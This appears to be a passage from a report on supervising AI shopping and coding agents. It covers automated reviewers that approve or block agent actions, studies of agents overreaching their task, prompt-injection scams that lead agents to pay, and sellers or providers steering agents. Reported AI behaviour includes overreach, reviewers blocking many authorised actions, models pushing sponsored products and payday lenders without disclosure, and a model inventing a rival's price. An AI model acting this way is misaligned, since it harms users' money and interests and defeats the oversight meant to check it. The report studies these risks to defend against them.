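Fatigue explains only part of this result, because most testers missed the command even when they had seen few prompts. Testers also added very little to the automated check, blocking only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that a tester approved. If either could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

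There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to shopping. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default. Each tester saw only one planted command, in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. People spending their own money have more reason to check, and $400 for a pair of socks is easier to recognise as wrong than a line of code. But paid testers who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than a programmer at the end of a long day.

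In a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review works better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users choose their own mode and the flagged sessions are not a random sample.

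Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans on 14 August. Newer versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that it would do the same for new sessions in most other Claude apps on those individual and team plans, so auto mode will soon review the work of many people who have never written a program.

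### How an automated reviewer decides

Auto mode reviews only some of the agent's actions. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do actions the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since the programmer can inspect and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to a separate model, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
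4. If the quick check flags an action, the model looks at it again and reasons before deciding.
5. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and hides the material the agent has read mainly to protect the reviewer from prompt injection.

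Anthropic tested the process on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' work. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But among 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, the second look raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

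In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a programmer asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A shopping agent's reviewer could similarly treat "sort out the flights" as permission to buy a nonrefundable fare.

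Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off the checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Its August experiment gives some reason to doubt that many people review so carefully, though a finance director who checks three large payments a week might. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

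OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains that the working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewing agent only decides whether the action should run.

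Of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer route after 4 of the refusals, so it stopped to ask the user 3 times instead of 720. Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach.

A shopping agent could search and fill baskets freely in the same way, but every purchase would need review because the money leaves the principal's control. The agent would interrupt the principal less often if the reviewer could approve more purchases with confidence. Neither company's figures for ordinary coding work show how many purchases that would be.

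### What happens when the request is vague

Both companies' own tests show much better results than the independent ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests with a clear purpose but deliberately vague limits. A typical request might be to delete old files, without specifying whose files the agent may delete.

Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the unauthorised changes, partly because 36.8% of all the changes were edits to project files, which it doesn't review. Among the 160 actions it did review, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the requests in their study were much more ambiguous than ordinary work.

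Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In the live runs, the three products' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the task. Yang and colleagues then recorded the proposed actions and had each product's reviewer judge them again, with and without a sentence saying what the agent was allowed to change. Reviewers don't always repeat their decisions, so the approval rates for the original requests differ slightly from those in the live runs.

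| Reviewer | Overreach approved, original request | Overreach approved, limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | Legitimate actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The sentence helped because 132 of the 143 bad actions broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. A careful person given only the same request would have missed many of these rules too. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence stating the limits, none of the agents proposed an action outside them in 384 attempts.

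Using a stronger model was much less effective. The stronger reviewer for Codex approved 82 of 84 bad actions, compared with 77 for the standard one. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 missed only 1 bad action in 24 because it refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in a separate set of tasks, up from 23 with the standard reviewer.

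These results give a principal a strong reason to write a mandate even if no merchant reads it. If the family's automated reviewer is given only "book us a beach holiday", it has no basis for rejecting a booking for the wrong weekend. With a mandate that states the dates, the budget and the rule about nonrefundable bookings, it can check the booking against each of them. However, Yang and colleagues took their added sentences from the test's answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. If the family's mandate leaves out the checked bags, the reviewer will probably miss them too.

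The reviewer also needs to know what it is approving. Some commands in the test cancelled a computing job identified only by a number, so a reviewer that couldn't see the earlier search results couldn't tell whose job it was. In a common test across several models, reviewers that were told the limits but not shown the search results missed 60% of such commands. Adding the results reduced the miss rate to 4%. A reviewer checking shoe sizes has the same problem when it sees only a product code. But search results can include text written by a dishonest seller, which is why Anthropic hides them.

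Codex's reviewer had a different weakness. It sometimes identified an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway because the likely damage was small or reversible. It approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. A reviewer that applied the same reasoning to spending might approve many small purchases that the user had not authorised.

The tests closest to payments are 16 banking tasks, which Yang and colleagues combined with 20 tasks on the chat service Slack. The reviewers blocked about 12% of authorised actions in Claude Code, 0.7% in Codex and 13% in Qwen Code. These rates vary too much for a general estimate of how often automated review would block a household's authorised spending.

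### An experiment with everyday tasks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared all three methods on tasks closer to a household's. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, including $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

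One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had already decided which actions to allow and which to send to the participant. A third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

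| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | about 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

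The 53.9% for automated review is a poor measure of the model's judgement. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with 3 of the 11 required ones, so a person approved every unwanted action that went ahead. If the model had been able to block those ten actions itself, it would have prevented all the overreach but also stopped three required actions.

The participants' own rules gave weaker protection mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Of the 140 rules, 114 (81%) were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Under the "ask" rules, 199 overreach actions went back to participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

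It is less clear why these participants approved so many requests. People who chose "never" saw no requests in that category, so the remaining participants may have been more permissive from the start. This can't explain the whole difference for the lounge pass, since 31 of the 35 participants had chosen "ask" for spending and 19 of those 31 bought it. Even if the other four would all have refused, that is 54% of the whole group. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already done the careful thinking, but the experiment can't establish that. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

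The groups were not fully randomised, because Yan first assigned people at random and then recruited more participants only for the group with standing rules. Among the 94 usable participants recruited before that, the standing-rules group still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. The difference between standing rules and automated review is less certain, and was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

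No real money was at stake, and some participants may have wanted the insurance. At least 84% of those asked in each group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan also counted as overreach. The experiment therefore measures how often people held the agent to its original task. That is useful to know about an agent that can spend money, but approving a $12 extra isn't always a mistake.

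People also caught far more in this experiment than in Anthropic's. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, described in ordinary language, and more than a third of them were overreach. Anthropic's testers were looking at code and had to find one dangerous command among many harmless ones. A household agent that rarely makes mistakes would also present few bad actions among many harmless ones, but it would hopefully describe them in ordinary language, as in Yan's experiment.

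### Writing rules that decide something

The four categories in Yan's experiment were probably too broad for most people to commit to. "Never spend money" would have blocked an airport ride the task required, and "always allow" would have permitted the lounge pass. A narrower rule could allow $40 nappy orders from one shop and forbid travel extras. But breadth was only part of the problem. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up that day and wanted to be able to decide later.

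Yan suggests letting the system learn from repeated answers. If a user keeps approving payments to the same recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient and ask the user to confirm it. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. Forestell described a future in which an agent that has asked a thousand times offers to stop asking, but those approvals are poor evidence of what the user wants if the user stopped reading after the first fifty. Before proposing a rule, the system could show a few past orders, including one the rule would have wrongly allowed, and ask whether the user would still have wanted them.

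Plain-language rules also have to be matched to the actions they cover. Yan built software that used a model to sort the agent's tools into categories. In a simulated test of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. A rule based on the merchant or amount avoids this uncertainty. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar rule for websites. Codex may reach expected addresses, can't reach forbidden ones and must get approval for unfamiliar ones.

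### Watching instead of approving

Some experienced users seem to supervise by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But the more experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

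Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

This is encouraging, but an agent may need more interruptions simply because nobody checked its earlier steps. Anthropic's figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, and the people who kept using Claude Code for 750 sessions may differ from those who gave up after ten. The approach also suits programming better than shopping. A programmer can stop a bad edit halfway and restore the old file, but someone who notices the wrong flight after the agent has paid may be too late to undo the purchase.

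The user can also let the agent finish a piece of work provisionally, then review it as a whole. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) present YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They built it because an approval prompt often doesn't show what a command will do. For example, a harmless-looking command to build a program can also read the user's secret keys. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see the effects of their commands corrected themselves. YoloFS held the changes from the other 3 for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS, with fewer interruptions.

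For the family trip, this would mean that the agent holds the flights and hotel in unpaid baskets and shows the parents the whole itinerary once. They would then be more likely to notice the distant hotel and the missing bags. A firm could similarly collect a week's invoices into one payment run. The drawback is delay, and a cheap fare may be gone before the rest of the itinerary is ready.

### Whether supervision makes people worse at supervising

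Margaret Mitchell, who argued against fully autonomous agents in 2025, has since written about the weakness in relying on human control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, the human operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, but must still step in when something unusual goes wrong.

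If a developer trains a model by treating a user's approval as a sign of success, a tired user who approves everything gives the model misleading feedback. Without anyone intending it, the model can learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careless approval more likely and lead to more misleading feedback.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a long plan that may be hard to follow. They partly accept that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that tired people often don't read explanations and that the explanations can be wrong.

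The argument seems stronger for firms than for households. A parent who has ordered nappies through an agent for two years still knows which size the baby wears, but an accounts clerk who has approved invoices an agent prepared for that long may have forgotten how to recognise a false one, and a new clerk may never have learned. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session in Anthropic's data is evidence of fading attention, not of this slower loss of skill. Much of the research on lost skills that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

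Their remedies include regular breaks, rotating the work between people, and having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. A firm could put a false invoice into each week's payment run and remove it before any money moves. If the clerk catches 6 of the first 10, the firm has a rough estimate of how well the approval step works. The firm should tell its staff about the false invoices and use the results to change the workload, because a clerk who fears a bad score may refuse legitimate invoices.

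### When asking is worth the interruption

An estimate like that makes it possible to calculate when asking a person is worthwhile. Let p again be the agent's error rate and L the loss from a wrong purchase. Let d be the chance that the reviewer catches an error and c the cost of asking, mostly in the reviewer's time. Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the errors, so the expected cost is (1 − d) × p × L + c. Asking is cheaper when

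d × p × L > c.

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time and a question costs $0.50, or about a minute of a person's time at $30 an hour. The smallest loss that justifies a question is c / (d × p).

| Reviewer | Chance of catching an error | Asking pays when the possible loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | $25 |
| As good as Yan's participants who approved every action | 59.6% | $42 |
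| As good as Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | $184 |
| As good as Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | about 5% | about $500 |

Applying these rates to purchases is only illustrative, since they come from a simulated day and from dangerous computer commands. A shopper might catch nearly every wrong shoe size but miss nearly all bad refund terms. Still, the calculation shows how much the answer depends on the reviewer's attention. A principal who assumes perfect attention will require approval for many purchases where asking costs more than it saves.

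If the family can return a $50 order for most of its price, the possible loss might be only $10, so asking isn't worth it even with a perfect reviewer. Asking about a nonrefundable $2,000 flight is worth it even if the reviewer catches only 5% of errors. ChatGPT Wallet's check on every purchase is therefore hard to justify as a way of catching mistakes on cheap, returnable goods, although this formula leaves out the check's value as evidence of consent.

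Asking a reviewer to approve cheap purchases takes time and can also leave them less attentive to expensive ones. Suppose a household places 40 orders a month, of which 36 could each lose $20 and 4 could each lose $500. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, asking about all 40 prevents an average loss of $7.40 and uses $20 of the reviewer's time. Asking only about the 4 expensive orders prevents $5.44 and uses $2 of time. If the reviewer checked those four more carefully and caught 59.6% of errors, the prevented loss would rise to about $24.

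Asking for fewer approvals doesn't guarantee that improvement. Yan's participants with automated review answered 10 requests instead of 18 but didn't block more overreach. The requests probably also need to show the dates, the refund terms and anything the agent changed from what the user originally asked for.

### Dividing the work

The formula has to include an automated reviewer's false blocks, which can outweigh its savings even though each check costs very little. Suppose a reviewer catches 89% of errors on purchases that could each lose $50. If 2% of purchases are errors, it saves an average of 89 cents per purchase. If each wrongly blocked purchase costs the principal $10 in lost benefit, wrongly blocking 0.4% of good purchases costs about 4 cents per purchase, so the reviewer is well worth having. Wrongly blocking 12% costs $1.18 per purchase, which is more than the reviewer saves.

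If doubtful purchases are sent to a person instead of blocked, a mistaken flag does much less harm, because it leads to a question rather than a lost purchase. But the person can then approve the bad purchases the reviewer caught, as Yan's participants often did. If the reviewer flags 89% of errors and the person refuses 13.6% of those, together they stop only about 12% of errors.

A principal can limit this problem by making some blocks hard to override. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending private data to outsiders, so a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command personally. A household could treat bank transfers to new payees the same way, with the agent preparing the details and a parent making the transfer in the bank's own app. This is inconvenient, but most families rarely send money to a new bank account.

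For the family's other purchases, a standing rule can cover nappies from the usual shop because the order is familiar, cheap and easy to return. Automated review suits moderately priced goods from unfamiliar shops, provided the reviewer has access to the family's limits and the contents of the basket. The parents should decide on the flights and hotel themselves, preferably from one itinerary and not right after approving many other purchases.

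## Protecting the agent from manipulation and conflicts of interest

Parents who review a single itinerary can spot the wrong weekend, but they can't see the hotels the agent left out. If every hotel on the list is far from the beach, they can review the list carefully, approve a hotel within budget, and still get a bad trip. The agent may have searched badly. It may also have followed new instructions from a web page, been persuaded by a hotel's own agent, or chosen a hotel that earns its provider a commission. In the last three cases, the agent stays within its limits while serving somebody other than the family.

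### Instructions hidden in a web page

A language model receives the family's request, a hotel's website and an email from an airline as one stream of text, and nothing in that text reliably shows which parts are instructions it should follow. Developers train models to put the user's request first, but this only makes a model less likely to follow instructions on a web page. Prompt injection exploits this weakness, and Willison worries about it more than about agents doing damage by accident.

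Scammers already target agents that can pay. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report from a security company, describes a website that posed as software documentation. The site used text hidden from human visitors to instruct AI agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler tested the scam on 26 models that had a browser and a payment tool, using no real money and setting no spending limit. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's older Gemini models.

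A $3 payment would pass almost any spending cap, but a list of approved payees would stop it. In Zscaler's second test, one model accepted a fake site imitating the cryptocurrency service DeBank when the site appeared among other pages, and a different model accepted it when it appeared alone. No model accepted the fake site when the real site appeared too. Another simple protection is therefore to have the agent start from a shop address the principal has saved, which is probably safer than starting from a search engine.

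Zhang and colleagues call the wider problem "misuse under valid authorization". In payment schemes such as x402, an online service answers an agent's request with a price and a payment address, and the agent sends the money and repeats the request. The wallet can check the signature and the amount, but the payee wrote the terms, and the payment doesn't guarantee that the service will deliver anything. PAuth's good results against altered requests are encouraging for payments that a task fixes in advance, but less so for payments to a service the agent has just discovered.

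### How often attacks succeed

In July 2026, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic commissioned the work and published the results, but had no access to the scenarios. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as financial fraud or a leak of private data.

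| Model | Check on its actions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | None | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None (full access) | 19.03% |

Auto-review cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%. Without a reviewer, the Claude models resisted almost every attack, so the choice of model mattered more than the reviewer in this test.

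Anthropic paid for the comparison and sells one of the two products tested. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published. The testers had refined their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks weren't tailored to the models in the table.

None of the 720 attack attempts succeeded, so the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper bound on the true success rate at about 0.4%. But that treats every attempt as independent, and the ten attempts at each scenario are far from independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to about 4%. Both bounds assume that future attacks will resemble the ones tested.

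An attacker who studies a particular defence can succeed much more often. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported within weeks that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by his account, works 80% of the time. The attack gets Claude Code to run harmful code from a downloaded file without detecting it. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop that code.

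Some attacks also succeeded in other tests from the summer of 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, 3.77% of attacks hidden in web pages, emails and files succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and slightly fewer against its two sister models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that when Gray Swan allowed attackers 15 attempts in a general test, their success rate was 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. It also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

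The chance that a given purchase goes wrong depends on how often the agent meets an attack as well as on these percentages. Suppose a household's agent reads 2,000 pages a month and one page in 10,000 (an invented figure) contains an attack. If 5.83% of attacks succeed, the household suffers one successful attack about every seven years. A provider with a million such households would see more than 11,000 a month. A risk that a family can reasonably accept may therefore still be a serious problem for the company that supplies its agent.

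### Separating instructions from content

Better training lowers the success rate, but a designer can also arrange the system so that text from a web page has less power. If the family wants white trainers in size 42 for under $100, a strict version could work like this:

1. One model reads only the family's request and writes a plan: check three named shops, then buy the cheapest match.
2. A second model, which has no access to payments or email, reads the shops' pages and fills in a form with the price, size and stock.
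3. Ordinary software checks the form against the family's limits and passes the order to the wallet.

A hostile page can still make the second model enter a false price, but it can't add a new payee or a second purchase because the form doesn't allow either.

Some useful jobs don't fit this design because the instructions are in the untrusted material. A parent may forward a school's email and write "do what this says". An invoice is riskier because the firm wants the agent to pay the amount shown to the account listed, and a forger would supply both details. The firm could check the account number against its own supplier records and send any new one to a person. This protects the money, but the agent can't finish those payments alone.

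Auto mode uses a looser separation. Anthropic scans pages, files and tool output for attempts to hijack the agent, and adds a warning before the agent reads anything suspicious. The automated reviewer then checks the agent's actions. The agent can still change its plan in response to what it reads, which makes it more useful than under the strict design but also more exposed to manipulation.

The loss in completed tasks varies widely. Anthropic's reviewer rarely blocked harmless actions in coding work, but it blocked far more of the authorised actions in Yang and colleagues' banking and chat tasks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed in the Trajectory Labs scenarios. That number matters because an agent that refused to open any web page would also have scored zero.

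### Sellers who write for agents

A seller may be able to influence an agent with an ordinary advertising sentence, without hiding an instruction. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much such sentences are worth. They showed a model two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. If the model still chose the product half the time at a 10% higher price, the sentence was worth 10%. They swapped the order of the products and the position of the sentence so that neither could explain the result.

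The full study covers seven models and 113,472 trials. These are some of the results for headphones:

| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the rival's text: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

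The last sentence let a seller charge GPT-4o's user about $29 more for a $130 pair of headphones. It is also the clearest case of manipulation in the table, since both descriptions give the same return rate. The other sentences contain some information, and a sensible shopper might pay a little extra for a product that experts recommend, if the claim is true.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the order. Each comparison used only six pairs of products, and rewording the task changed the strongest effects by up to about eight points. GPT-4o is also an old model. Claude Sonnet's numbers are low partly because it reacts strongly to price. When prices were equal, it too tended to prefer the product that experts recommended.

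The shop's layout can have a larger effect than the seller's wording. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop page with eight products in two rows, and randomly varied their positions, badges, prices and ratings. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight kinds of product, and fitted a model in which each product j has a score Uⱼ and the agent chooses it with probability

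e^(Uⱼ) / (e^(U₁) + … + e^(U₈)).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge raises a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24%. The badge adds 1.06 to the product's score, which multiplies its odds of selection by e^1.06, or about 2.9. Because the price term in the score is −1.623 × ln(price), the seller could raise the price by 92% (a factor of e^(1.06/1.623), or 1.92) before losing the advantage. A "Sponsored" label lowered the same 10% chance to 8.9%.

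Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain list of data instead of a page. An agent's software could shuffle the list and have the model choose again for several different orders, which would take some computing time but wouldn't depend on the model following an instruction.

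Sellers can also use AI to tailor product descriptions to these preferences. When Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the best one raised the product's share by 23.6 points.

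### When agents buy from agents

In the family holiday example, the airline's agent made a counteroffer that dropped the checked bags. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study dealings like this between agents. Customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

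The customer's gain from a purchase is U = V × F − P, where P is the price and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is the value of getting what the customer wanted, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice the average price. If the average meal costs $12, a customer who buys a suitable one for $11 gains $24 − $11 = $13. If the restaurant lacks the parking they asked for, they lose $11.

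When the search gave agents the three best-matching businesses, some models came close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search, increasing the number of results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

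The models also tended to take the first offer, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never choosing the third. Even in its best result, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by charging less.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses try to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors or injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to businesses that used injected instructions. But in some tests Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer, so an agent that is hard to fool may still be bad at comparing prices.

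The market in these experiments involved little real haggling. Buecheler and colleagues cite a bargaining simulation in which sellers' agents got higher prices when they were instructed to anchor, which means opening with a figure that pulls the negotiation their way. Claude Opus 5.5 used a more dishonest tactic as a buyer when it invented a rival's price in Vending-Bench.

Simple rules outside the model could help with several of these problems. The wallet could block payment until the agent has collected three offers or waited ten minutes. Software could compare the final offer with the original request line by line, which would have revealed the missing bags even if the airline's agent never mentioned them. With the waiting rule, however, the cheapest seat may go to a faster buyer.

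### When merchants pay the provider

A provider's interests can conflict with the principal's if the provider earns a commission, which is a share of each sale, or sells paid placement, which puts a merchant's product in front of the agent or its user. A ranked list can hide either arrangement, because its order may reflect price and quality, what merchants paid, or a mixture.

Suppose two hotels would suit the family equally well. One costs $2,000 and pays the provider a 12% commission, and the other costs $1,700 and pays 4%. The provider earns $240 from the first and $68 from the second. If it steers the family to the first, it earns $172 more and the family spends $300 more, while still staying within budget.

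Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but expects business models to change. OpenAI did charge merchants for sales through Instant Checkout, and it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

Models generally do what a provider asks when a sponsorship conflicts with the user's interests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models background instructions that mentioned sponsoring airlines, and most of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. When a user had already picked the cheaper airline, the open-weight models still brought up the sponsored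 one in 42% of cases, and in 72% of those they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

This problem differs from prompt injection because the instruction comes from the company that runs the agent. Making the model better at ignoring instructions from third parties won't help, and the problem could get worse if the model also follows its provider more closely.

### A duty of loyalty

Financial advisers can face a similar conflict when someone else pays them to recommend a product that their client can't easily judge. Wagman points out that regulators responded with disclosure rules and a duty to act in the client's best interest. She wants enforceable standards that specify whose interests shopping agents serve, how they disclose paid influence, and how an outsider can verify that they followed the user's mandate.

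The comparison seems fair for a $5,000 holiday. It fits nappies less well, since no client would expect a reasoned recommendation for them, but a steady bias would be hardest to notice in small purchases. If a provider added 3% to each of a household's 40 monthly orders of $50, the household would pay an extra $60 a month without any single purchase looking odd.

Verifying that an agent is loyal to its user is harder than requiring it to be. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an accurate and balanced answer can still steer the user towards what a sponsor wants. An agent may also steer the user before it gives an answer, for example by never asking whether they want to be near a beach. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) argues for studying an agent's questions as well as its answers.

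An auditor could test for the bias by giving the agent the same request many times, with a commission on one of two equally good hotels in half the runs and no commission in the rest. If the commission raises that hotel's share of bookings from 50% to 70%, about 90 runs of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the share rises only to 55%, the auditor needs nearly 1,600 of each. A regulator could do that many runs, but a family that books one trip a year could not. The auditor would also need the provider's real instructions and payment terms, and would have to repeat the test after each update.

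### Whether disclosure and competition are enough

The argument against a new duty is that providers need only disclose who pays them, since users who dislike the arrangement can choose another agent. Maier and colleagues' results give this view some support. When the user added a short request for a neutral comparison table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI ones. They suggest that better-informed users and price-comparison sites could solve much of the problem. A family could save such a request as a standing instruction with almost no effort.

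But the model had already been given both flights, and a table can't include a hotel that the provider left out of the search. The models had received only a gentle hint about sponsors, and a provider could give firmer orders. Maier and colleagues also don't think tables or comparison sites would solve their most worrying case. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the open-weight models promoted them to users in financial distress 96% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials.

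Labels had little effect in an experiment with people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to receive. They had secretly designated a random fifth of the titles as "sponsored". The last column below shows what share of the titles people identified as promoted were actually sponsored, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

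| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
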